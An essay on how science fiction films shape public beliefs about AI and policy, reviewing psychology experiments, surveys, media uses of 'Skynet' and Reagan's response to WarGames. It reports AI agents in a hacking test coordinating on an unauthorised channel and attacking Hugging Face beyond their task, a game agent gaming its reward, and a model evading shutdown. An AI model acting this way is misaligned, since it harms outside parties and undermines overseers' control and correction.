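Kim Stanley Robinson, who wrote a well-known series of novels about settling Mars, thinks readers can see both the present and the future in science fiction. In a short piece for *Nature* in 2017, he compared the genre to a pair of 3D glasses. One lens shows a serious attempt to portray a possible future, and the other shows a metaphor for the present. When the two images merge, Robinson says, the reader sees history, with their own time as one moment in it. He adds that this isn't prediction, by which he seems to mean that the writer isn't claiming that this particular future will happen.

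Robinson was describing how science fiction affects readers, and his comparison is not evidence that the future seen through the first lens is accurate. But it explains how someone can fully trace a story's origins without addressing its forecast. In 1914, Wells was looking at the European powers through one lens and at Soddy's radium through the other.

### A real case to set beside the films

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on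 an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Parts of this incident resemble a film plot. The agents cooperated through a channel that the people in charge had not approved, and they attacked an organisation outside the test. OpenAI was also slow to find out. It reports in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

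Other parts do not match the films. The attack was on a company's computers, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew. The agents did not decide that humanity was a threat. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored. About 500 of them did not join in, whereas the machines in films tend to act together. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, so they did not take it up on their own initiative, although no one had given them Hugging Face as a target.

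A few matching details do not show that *The Terminator* was partly right, because a film has hundreds of details and some will resemble almost any event. People can also choose the film after the event. *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer tries to launch real missiles to win a game, is closer to what METR described than *The Terminator* is, but the match would be more impressive if somebody had named the film in June.

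Researchers had a better precedent than either film in a real program that OpenAI described in 2016. OpenAI had trained it to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program went round in circles hitting the same targets, which scored more points, while crashing into other boats and catching fire. The case involved no malice and little drama, but it had already shown researchers that a system may pursue a score in ways its makers never wanted.

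## How stories change what audiences believe about AI

Someone who heard in August 2026 that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face probably thought of Skynet before thinking of a program that drove a boat in circles. Films supply the image of Skynet. Having that image in mind is different from expecting a machine to start a war, and both are different from wanting the government to regulate AI companies. People who argue about the influence of science fiction often treat these as one effect, but a woman can imagine a robot uprising in detail, think it will never happen, and still want strict rules because she fears for her job.

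Most of what psychologists know about how fiction changes beliefs comes from studies of stories unrelated to AI. They have found several ways fiction can do this, but the studies of films and robots support only some of them.

### Absorption in a story

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story so deep that readers stop noticing the room around them. Psychologists measure it by asking people questions such as how well they could picture themselves in the scene and how much the story moved them.

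Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed the measure and published their experiments with it in 2000. They gave people a story called "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The readers then answered questions about the real world, including how common such violence is and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. The more absorbed readers were, the more closely their answers matched the story. It generally made no difference whether Green and Brock presented the story as fact or fiction.

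Readers who already feared violent strangers might find such a story more absorbing, which would produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. Green and Brock therefore instructed some readers to focus on the wording instead of the events. Those readers were less absorbed and adopted less of what the story implied.

One explanation is that absorbed readers don't argue back. In another of the experiments, 69 people marked anything in the story that seemed false to them, and the more absorbed ones marked less. Later evidence is mixed. Emily Moyer-Gusé and Robin Nabi (2010) showed students either a television drama or a factual programme about teenage pregnancy. Students who identified with a character in the drama argued back less, as the researchers had predicted, but those who were more absorbed in it argued back more. So people can be absorbed in a film while arguing with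 it, and *The Terminator* contains more to dispute than most films, including a time machine.

### Facts that readers keep

Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) wrote short stories that mentioned factual claims in passing, some correct and some wrong. After reading the stories, people took a general knowledge quiz. Those who had read a correct claim were more likely to give the right answer, and those who had read a wrong one were more likely to repeat the mistake. They also tended to believe they had known the answer before the experiment, even when it was wrong.

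People may be more careful with stories about robots than with stories about ordinary life. David Rapp and colleagues tested something close to this by putting the same information in a fantastic or a mundane setting. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reports that readers still used information from the fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from the mundane ones.

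That caution may weaken over time. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in 2007 that a story changed people's beliefs more after two weeks than it had straight away. The usual explanation is that people forget where they got a claim sooner than the claim itself.

Unlike quiz answers, the main claims in films about AI usually can't be checked yet. Nobody can look up whether a sufficiently advanced computer will want to survive. But viewers can pick up smaller assumptions, such as that AI comes in a metal body. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, about a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots. Films are an obvious source of that association, but newspapers also illustrate articles about AI with pictures of robots, and the survey can't separate the two influences.

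### What comes to mind first

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called availability. In a 1973 experiment, they read out lists of men's and women's names. Each list had slightly more names of one sex, but the names of the other sex were more famous. Of the 99 people asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

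Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues found that the effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. They asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Students who tried to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it.

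This evidence suggests that people will overrate the risk of a robot war, which films have made easy to picture, and underrate dangers that are hard to picture. But people have no reason to think an election or an unfamiliar disease is fictional, whereas anyone who pictures Skynet also remembers that it comes from a film and may discount the image for that reason.

### Years of watching

In the 1970s George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed that television shapes beliefs slowly, by repeating the same kinds of story for years, a process they called cultivation. American television showed far more crime than there was in American life, so they compared heavy and light viewers. The heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own chance of encountering violence.

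This was a survey and not an experiment, and critics soon reanalysed the data. Heavy television viewers differed from light viewers in income, age and where they lived, and much of the pattern disappeared once the critics allowed for several such differences together. In 1997 Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined two decades of cultivation studies and found an average correlation of about 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people.

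Even that estimate may be too high for AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found no significant link between the hours Americans spent watching television and their support for AI. That doesn't rule out cultivation by science fiction in particular, which the same survey also examined.

### What people picture

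In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults, starting with an open-ended question about what came to mind when they thought of artificial intelligence. The most common answer was robots, from 554 people. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 56, or about 3%, mentioned the end of the world or machines taking over. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous.

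That was before ChatGPT, and people could answer the question in one word. Science fiction comes up much more often when researchers ask people to describe a bad future at length. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT came out. None was studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven still mentioned it.

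The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, whether or not either was likely. For the bad future, students described wars against robots and machine dictatorships, and about a third of the sample at some point just named a film ("Like the Matrix!") and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. The good futures were vaguer. Students hoped for better healthcare or for robots that would do the washing-up, and hardly any drew on a film. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap, and think it arises because the culture offers far more detailed stories of disaster than of success.

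Films may have shaped the students' answers, but interviews can't establish that. People might find a disaster easier to describe than a well-run society even if they had never seen a film, just as a house fire is easier to describe than a house in which nothing goes wrong. One student said something similar, that bad futures have more potential for drama. If so, the films and the students' answers have a common cause.

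The interviews are better evidence that people can pick up a film's story without watching it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew the plots from friends or online jokes. Researchers who sort people by which films they have seen will therefore classify some people who know the story as unexposed to it.

### What people expect and what worries them

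Vicsek and Pinter asked separately what the students thought would really happen, and most did not expect the futures they had just described. Only two of the 60 called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest thought it exaggerated real problems. Many put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away and considered the modest good futures, with robots helping around the house, more achievable. These answers are hard to reconcile with a simple version of availability, in which the easiest future to imagine should also seem the most likely.

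A few students had reacted against the films and viewed AI more kindly because they thought directors were so determined to make it look bad. Students in the later group relied less on films, because most had used ChatGPT or something like it, and they talked more about jobs and false information. But some of them found the films less far-fetched because a program could already hold a conversation.

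Sixty students in one city can't show how common these reactions are. Larger surveys can, but their questions about fiction have mostly been less careful. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States, chosen to match the census on age, education and gender. Most thought that AI could replace human jobs, and few thought it could feel emotion. Respondents who believed that films and games portray AI realistically were more likely to see it as a possible romantic partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or spies on people.

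Nader and colleagues treat this as a sign that entertainment influences beliefs, but the two opinions might go together almost by definition. A person who thinks, for whatever reason, that robots could destroy humanity will naturally say that a film in which they try is realistic. The survey asked for both opinions at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

Cave and colleagues also asked their British respondents how they felt about the eight stories, which is a different question from what they expected to happen. Only the stories that AI would make daily life easier and help people live longer made people more excited than concerned. The other two supposed hopes, AI as the perfect companion and AI as a source of military strength, worried people more than they excited them.

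Few respondents had heard the companion story before, so most of those who were worried by it must have been reacting to the single sentence in the survey, not to hearing the story repeatedly. Respondents also felt that they had little say in how AI develops, because governments and companies would decide. People can form that view from business news alone, without any influence from fiction.

### Which policies people support

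Autonomous weapons are a good test of whether films affect policy, because campaigners who want to ban them call them "killer robots" and their opponents accuse them of scaremongering. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on this in 2018 and described it on the political science website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series on a list they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave an opinion on the weapons. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" affected people's opinions.

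Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had reported earlier that the phrase didn't change support for a ban, and concluded that people fear such weapons because the weapons are frightening. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the heaviest viewers were even more opposed if they had just been thinking about films.

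That last result deserves more weight than the comparison between fans and everyone else, because fans were chosen at random to get the film questions first, so the two groups of fans should have been alike in other ways. Still, it shows only that remembering films can sharpen an opinion, not that films produced it. The heaviest viewers were also a small part of the sample, and comparing enough small groups will sometimes turn up a difference by luck. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons for keeping humans in charge of decisions to kill.

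Brewer and colleagues surveyed their respondents again after six months, and 1,205 of the original sample answered in September and October 2020. Both times, respondents said how far they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4. Science fiction viewing on its own did not predict any change. People who often followed technology news became more favourable, by about 0.3 points compared with those who rarely did. News about AI was mostly positive at the time.

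The researchers did find that watching science fiction was associated with a change of opinion in combination with other habits. Adding their coefficients gives the following figures for each step up in viewing, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week.

| Follows technology news | Talks about technology with friends, family or colleagues | Change in support for AI with each step up in science fiction viewing |
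|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | +0.02 |
| Nearly every day | Rarely | +0.20 |
| Rarely | Nearly every day | −0.25 |
| Nearly every day | Nearly every day | −0.07 |

Perhaps people who follow the news learn to connect the films with helpful uses of AI, while people who mostly talk to friends repeat the frightening parts. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers fits that idea. People supported AI most when they saw a positive description of it with pictures of harmless robots, and least when they saw a warning with images such as Skynet. But the combinations in the table improved predictions of people's later opinions by less than 1%, which gives campaigners little reason to expect that a film would change public opinion.

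Evidence also suggests that people's judgement of an AI future depends very little on how probable they find it. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments over the next decade, including AI that sees humans as a threat. Whether people regarded a development as good or bad depended almost entirely on the risks and benefits they saw in it, and had no significant relation to how likely they thought it was. The researchers compared averages for each development, which makes the link with risks and benefits look stronger than it would for individuals.

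In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic experts about the same 71 AI developments that the public had rated. The experts thought the developments were more likely than the public did, but less risky and more welcome. So a film that convinced people that powerful AI was coming would not necessarily make them want to stop it.

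Fiction can also change some political opinions while leaving related ones unchanged. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a brutal government. Afterwards, people were more willing to say that radical political action, including violence, can be justified, though they did not trust their own government any less. If stories about AI work the same way, a survey that asks only whether people expect an AI takeover could miss a change in what they think would be justified in response to one.

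### Friendly machines and trust

Most experiments in which people read or watched a story about a robot have featured a friendly one. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. One group saw *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. The other saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The two groups found their films equally absorbing.

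Students who had seen the robot said they had a much clearer idea of what robots could do for old people, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still there two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot themselves or to get one for a relative. The researchers emphasise an indirect link, in which students with a clearer idea of the robots found them more in keeping with their own principles, and students who found them so were keener to use one. Only the film was assigned at random, so part of this link could come from students who already liked robots.

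The students were also rating how clear their idea was, not whether it was correct. *Robot and Frank* shows a machine that converses easily, does the housework and learns to pick locks. A student could finish the film with a very clear idea of a service robot that nobody was able to build.

*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) reports a field experiment in which 75 people met the Telenoid, a pale, childlike robot with stumps for limbs, which many people find unsettling. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story, some read a factual leaflet about the robot, and some got nothing. The story's readers found the Telenoid less eerie than either of the other groups did. In a summary for the blog OnFiction, Zhu (2015) suggests that the story prepared people for the meeting by giving the robot a context. Since the leaflet did not work as well, information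 alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. However, a human operator controls the Telenoid remotely and speaks through it, so the result concerns what people will tolerate in a robot's appearance and is little evidence of whether they trust an AI's judgement.

Remembering robots from films, even threatening ones, may make people more comfortable with robots. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 older adults (average age 66) about robots they remembered from films. The more robots they could recall, the less anxious they were about robots. The researchers were surprised that it didn't matter what the remembered robots were like, according to Penn State, where they worked. The robots people remembered most often included the helpful ones in *Star Wars* and *Wall-E*, but also the Terminator.

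Familiarity is one explanation, but people who like robots probably watch more films about them and remember those films better. A good memory could matter too, since a 70-year-old who can list six film robots may also be more confident about learning to use a new machine.

None of these three studies was about chatbots, the AI that most people now use. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, explains why fiction might affect what people believe about them. AI characters need to talk to take part in scenes, so audiences get used to treating fluent speech as a sign of intelligence. The novelist L. R. Lam adds that people who grew up with conscious AI characters may think chatbots are more than they are, and trust their answers without checking them.

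The argument is plausible, and it would mean that friendly robots can mislead people as badly as murderous ones. But Singler herself says that science fiction is not to blame, since people bring many other ideas to a chatbot, including religious ones. People also confided in ELIZA before HAL or R2-D2 had appeared on screen. In a stronger test, researchers would change what people expect of a chatbot and then let them talk to it.

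In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk with a chatbot about mental health, after telling some that it cared about them, some that it was manipulative, and some that it had no motives. Those who expected it to care found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, so a belief about a machine's motives can change how people judge a real conversation. But the researchers supplied that belief in a short description, and we can still only guess whether a film seen years earlier can do the same.

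Comparisons between Japan, the home of Astro Boy, and the West don't establish whether stories change what people believe about AI either. *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,015 students from 48 countries at a Japanese university about AI that monitors and manages workers. About 64% of the Japanese students were trusting, while 75% of those from Europe and North America were worried or neutral. But the researchers didn't ask which stories the students knew, and the foreign students had all chosen to study in Japan. The study also hadn't been peer reviewed.

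### Why comparing fans with other people misleads

Several of these studies compare people who have watched a lot of science fiction with people who haven't, but people choose what they watch. Suppose that films have no effect on opinions about autonomous weapons, and that 60% of people interested in military technology oppose such weapons, compared with 30% of everyone else. If 70% of science fiction fans have that interest but only 20% of other people do, then 51% of the fans and 36% of the others will oppose the weapons. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 15 percentage points that no film had caused.

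Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the interest and allowing for it, as Brewer and colleagues did with age, education, income, politics and religion, but they can allow only for what they thought to ask about. Brewer and colleagues also interviewed the same people twice. This removes differences that existed at the start, but it doesn't help if fans and other people would have changed their minds at different rates anyway.

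Random assignment deals with all of this, but the experiments have been small. With 28 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. In the *Robot and Frank* experiment, the margin of error for the film's effect on willingness to use a robot ran from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds on a five-point scale, so the film might have raised willingness considerably or slightly lowered it. Detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is more typical of how media affect opinions, requires about 400 people in each group.

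A decisive study would be larger than that, because it would need several groups. Some people would watch films about dangerous AI, some would watch films about friendly AI, and some would watch equally exciting films with no AI. Another group would get the same warnings from a documentary, to separate the effect of the story from the effect of the information. The researchers would use several films of each kind, since a result from *Robot and Frank* alone may depend on its particularly charming robot. They would ask people what they pictured, what they expected and which laws they wanted, and would ask again months later, preferably in a survey that seemed unrelated to the films, so that people would be less likely to guess its purpose.

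Even that study would measure only how a few more films affect people who already know the plot of *The Terminator*. It couldn't measure the effect of having grown up with such stories, because there is no suitable comparison group. Economists have occasionally got round this problem with other kinds of fiction. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied Brazil, where the Globo television network reached different areas in different years and its soap operas mostly showed small families. Women in areas that received the signal went on to have fewer children than women in areas that didn't yet have it. A similar study of AI would need a place that the stories reached late, where people had been asked about thinking machines before the stories arrived.

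## How stories enter public argument about AI risk

The surveys and experiments so far give little sign that films change the average person's opinion about AI policy. But people who argue about AI still use films to name a danger quickly or to dismiss one. Once in a while, a film also leads a general, a president or someone else with far more influence than the average survey respondent to ask whether a danger is real.

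### Skynet as shorthand

Some people started calling 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day" after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported the name for the Associated Press four days later, in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*. The name marks the day the news frightened people, more than a week after the attack had ended.

Kellman and Bahr wrote that Skynet now looked more like a forecast than it had in 1984, but added that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". They also compared the hack to the scene in *Aliens* where the alien queen learns to use a lift, and to the one in *Jurassic Park* where velociraptors open a door. Neither scene involves a machine, but in both, as in the hack, a captive gets out in a way its keepers did not expect. In the first two *Terminator* films, though, Skynet controls the missiles because its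 makers deliberately put it in charge of them, not because it escaped.

Two months later, in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, on American public radio (NPR), Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow discussed what films about killer AI reveal about the present. Scott Detrow, a presenter, had been thinking about *The Terminator* for two years and could not believe that James Cameron's old films now felt like "really important real-life warnings", though he said that AI was nowhere near seizing nuclear silos. He was using the film to express how worried he was, and did not expect its plot to come true.

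Geoff Brumfiel, who covers science, chose *Ex Machina* because viewers realise at the end that they never knew what Ava was thinking. He had the same feeling about the Hugging Face agents. He said nobody had told them to attack the company, but they had a task and this was how they went about it. He said 1,200 agents were all trying to break in, although METR had counted about 700. He did not think people were heading for the *Terminator* scenario "just yet".

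So in one summer Skynet stood for an escape, for a general sense of alarm and for a war that nobody in the discussion expected soon. Listeners have to infer which is meant and may get it wrong. Bill Gates warned in 2026 that AI could contribute to a billion deaths, partly by helping malicious people develop biological weapons. A writer for Tom's Guide introduced that warning by saying he had seen *The Terminator* far too many times and was worried about something like Cyberdyne Systems, the company that builds Skynet (Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates warned everyone that AI could cause a billion deaths*). Stopping a terrorist from misusing a chatbot requires different precautions from stopping a computer from attacking its owners.

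The word "Skynet" also covers things that have little to do with one another. NDTV's *The Skynet Question*, an Indian broadcaster's article from November 2026, discusses a real American programme called Skynet, which used phone records to track suspected terrorists, then cheap military drones, and then tests in which AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Only the models' behaviour in those tests resembles that of the machine in the film.

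In most of this coverage, journalists brought in the films. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests AI for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember the Hugging Face report as "the first true AI safety incident". Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, told NPR that an AI that went rogue could "utterly dominate us", and NPR's Detrow then thought of *The Matrix*. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, compared AI companies to tobacco and oil companies in a speech in October. The gossip site RadarOnline reported the speech in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) and added a list of films that included *Her*, in which the AIs physically harm no one and eventually leave.

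### Whether *The Terminator* is a fair comparison

People who work on AI risk often dislike comparisons to *The Terminator*. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, the political writer Matthew Yglesias (2022) argued that they should embrace them. When he mentioned the comparison to Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, she reacted very negatively. He thought the problem was that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, while he meant Skynet, the AI that does its damage off screen.

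In the first Terminator film, Skynet turns against everyone, and in the second it turns against the operators who try to switch it off. Yglesias concludes that the makers of such a machine will not fully understand how it thinks, so they have to get the design right before they start it.

Yglesias also likes the politics of the series. Sarah Connor, the heroine, destroys the research that leads to Skynet, but the third film reveals that she has only delayed it. Yglesias finds this realistic, because armies afraid of their rivals will keep building weapons even after someone blows up a laboratory. He wrote that a law against the research would hand the lead to China, so somebody has to work out how to build a powerful AI that is safe. The films support his point about sabotage better than his point about laws, because nobody in them tries a treaty.

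He argues on practical grounds that few people will read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he admits to having skimmed, while millions have seen the films. He adds that AI researchers who don't believe in the danger complain about *The Terminator*, and takes this as good evidence that researchers who do believe in it should use the film. That doesn't follow, because both groups may dislike the film for misrepresenting what the second group is worried about.

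The best argument against comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* is that it may put off engineers and policy specialists, many of whom already thought in 2022 that AI risk sounded silly. If they think first of the Terminator himself, they may stop listening before the speaker can explain about Skynet. Worse, they may suspect that the speaker got the fear from the film. The comparison might still win over other audiences, and nobody seems to have measured whether the gain outweighs the loss. The nearest evidence is the finding that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made no difference to support for a ban, which suggests that both sides overrate the choice of words.

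Even people who understand the comparison may not act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about human extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They are campaigners choosing a message and did not test films, so this is only indirect evidence against Yglesias, who conceded he was not sure how much public awareness matters.

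The film misleads people about robot bodies and about malice. Yglesias calls the bodies a red herring, since a computer needs no body to fire a missile. He says less about malice. Skynet sets out to exterminate people, while researchers mostly worry about AI that is indifferent to them. Humans, for example, have wiped out many species without hating them, by farming the land they lived on.

The film also makes self-awareness the turning point. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning and the war begins, so viewers may conclude that a machine is safe as long as it isn't conscious. NDTV's article likewise moves from the shutdown tests to the question of whether AI is becoming sentient. According to NDTV, Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model evaded shutdown in 7 out of 100 runs, but that result means the same thing whether or not o3 felt anything. Bostrom warned in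 2003, in a passage that Baker quotes, that treating superintelligence as if it were human is "a most fecund source of misconceptions".

Yglesias gives an example of small talk in which someone asks an AI safety researcher whether the job is like *The Terminator*. The researcher says "Basically!" and then explains that the worry is Skynet, not androids with shotguns. The comparison is fair when it comes with that explanation, but newspaper headlines rarely have room for it.

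### "Just science fiction"

People who doubt the danger can use the same films to dismiss it quickly. The best-known dismissal came in 2015, when Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". In 2019, when a new *Terminator* film came out, the BBC reported that such films could create misplaced fears and quoted Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook: "The reality is, that's not going to happen." In 2022 Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, wrote that "focusing on these sci-fi issues" kept up a collective panic while people neglected the actual risks.

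These remarks sound alike, but their claims differ. Ng allowed that superintelligence was possible but said it was too far off to worry about. Pistilli complained about attention, and she could be right even if the distant danger were real. Only Grefenstette denied that it would happen. The BBC supported him by saying that the AI of the day could play board games or recognise faces but was a long way from controlling a body. Yglesias agreed that this was true of the programs of the time, but replied that nobody had feared that a Go program would start a war.

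People who dismiss an idea by comparing it to a film may be right, but they need a reason that doesn't depend on the film. When Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence system in 1983, critics called it "Star Wars" to make it sound like a fantasy. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the panel that advised the project on computing, resigned in 1985 because he didn't think anyone could make its software trustworthy. Unlike the nickname, his objection gave a reason that an engineer could check. The political scientist Ian Reynolds (2023) mentions both the nickname and the resignation in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

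Ng, Grefenstette and Pistilli made these remarks before AI agents had broken into anybody's servers, so their views may have changed since. After the break-ins, in October 2026, David Linthicum, a consultant on AI and computer security, told Tom's Guide that superintelligent systems wiping out humanity by themselves "remain mostly hypothetical". He listed the Hugging Face attack among the real and present dangers, as a case of a company running AI without proper controls, and said the biggest threat was humans who don't know how to use the technology.

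This is a reasonable reading of what happened, but his view is closer to the films than he suggests. He said an AI catastrophe would require "massive integration failures, poor governance, and intentional misuse". In the Terminator films, the first two are how Skynet gains control of its missiles. Someone can believe that human incompetence is the root of the problem and still fear what the machine would do as a result.

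Donald Trump did not change his mind in public either. According to RadarOnline, a weak source, he said that predictions of AI killing people "won't happen" and that the country that wins the race will have a major advantage. The second statement is a reason to want the technology but has no bearing on whether it is dangerous. Turner answered people who call the risks fake by saying that "Big tobacco lied about lung cancer" and that big oil lied about the climate. The comparison, like the dismissal it answers, judges a claim by its source. It gives a reason to distrust a company's reassurances, but tobacco companies were wrong because smoking causes cancer, which researchers had to establish by studying smokers.

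The belief that films make people afraid of AI is still common. In August 2026, when *Terminator 2* returned to German cinemas, a regional newspaper ran a headline about how science fiction had made us afraid of AI (Walsroder Zeitung's *Hasta la vista, Terminator!*). But the article lists a diluted culture, lost jobs and deepfakes among people's fears before it turns to whether AI could seize power as it does in the films.

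### Reagan and *WarGames*

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer, believes he has found a new game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote it with Walter Parkes, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged for the White House to have a copy.

The following Wednesday, Reagan met members of Congress and his senior officials to discuss missiles and arms talks. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, the president put down his notes and recounted the plot in detail while some of his listeners hid their smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Memos, studies and working groups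 followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

Kaplan's book shows the warning was much older than the film. Vessey could answer within a week because he asked Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and knew how easily its experts broke into other countries' communications. In 1967 an engineer named Willis Ware had warned that anyone who got into one part of a computer network could roam through the rest. The chief scientist of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, begged not to have to deal with security yet. Thirteen years later Lasker and Parkes asked Ware whether a teenager could reach a military computer by telephone. He told them it was possible because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open.

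In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, concludes that a warning specialists had failed to get across reached President Reagan through Hollywood. He calls *WarGames* a more potent way of escalating the issue.

The documents fit that account but don't prove it. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a twelve-page draft with nearly the same title as the directive, is dated 1 September 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question. Officials may have written it quickly because the president was interested, or they may have had much of it ready. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), justifies the policy by the rapid growth of computing and telecommunications.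 Another version of the directive refers to "the hostile intelligence threat", meaning foreign spies rather than teenagers (*National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*). Congress was also interested in computer security, and federal auditors at the GAO later cited a House subcommittee's April 1984 report on it.

Mark Weinberg, a press officer who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that it was "just not true" that films influenced Reagan's policy on the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. This contradicts Kaplan less than it seems to, because Kaplan's account concerns computer security, and Weinberg agreed that the film had stayed on the president's mind. Reagan also watched films at Camp David most weekends, and hardly any of them led to a directive, which suggests that a film was not enough by itself.

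*WarGames* most likely affected when the White House acted. It prompted the president to ask a question his officials could already answer, and they then had to write something. The film also helped in Congress, where, according to Bankston, committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking. But its effect on the White House did not last. Congress refused to let the NSA oversee the security of civilian computers, and Kaplan writes that the subject vanished from high politics for a dozen years.

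Reagan's officials also acted on only half of the plot. In *WarGames*, the danger comes from both the hacker and the computer, which controls the missiles and keeps trying to fire them. General James Hartinger, who commanded the base the writers visited, liked the message that humans should stay in the loop, and told the writers that the Defense Department kept pressing him to remove people from it. The directive dealt with break-ins, which officials knew how to handle and an agency was eager to take on.

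David Kirby, who studies scientists who advise on films, calls this sort of influence the *WarGames* effect. He told MEL Magazine that the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space heading for Earth, hoped to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously. He said that public hearings followed. People who object to *Terminator* comparisons expect films to have the opposite effect. But an asteroid has no personality for a film to get wrong, so viewers are left with fewer misconceptions.

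### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

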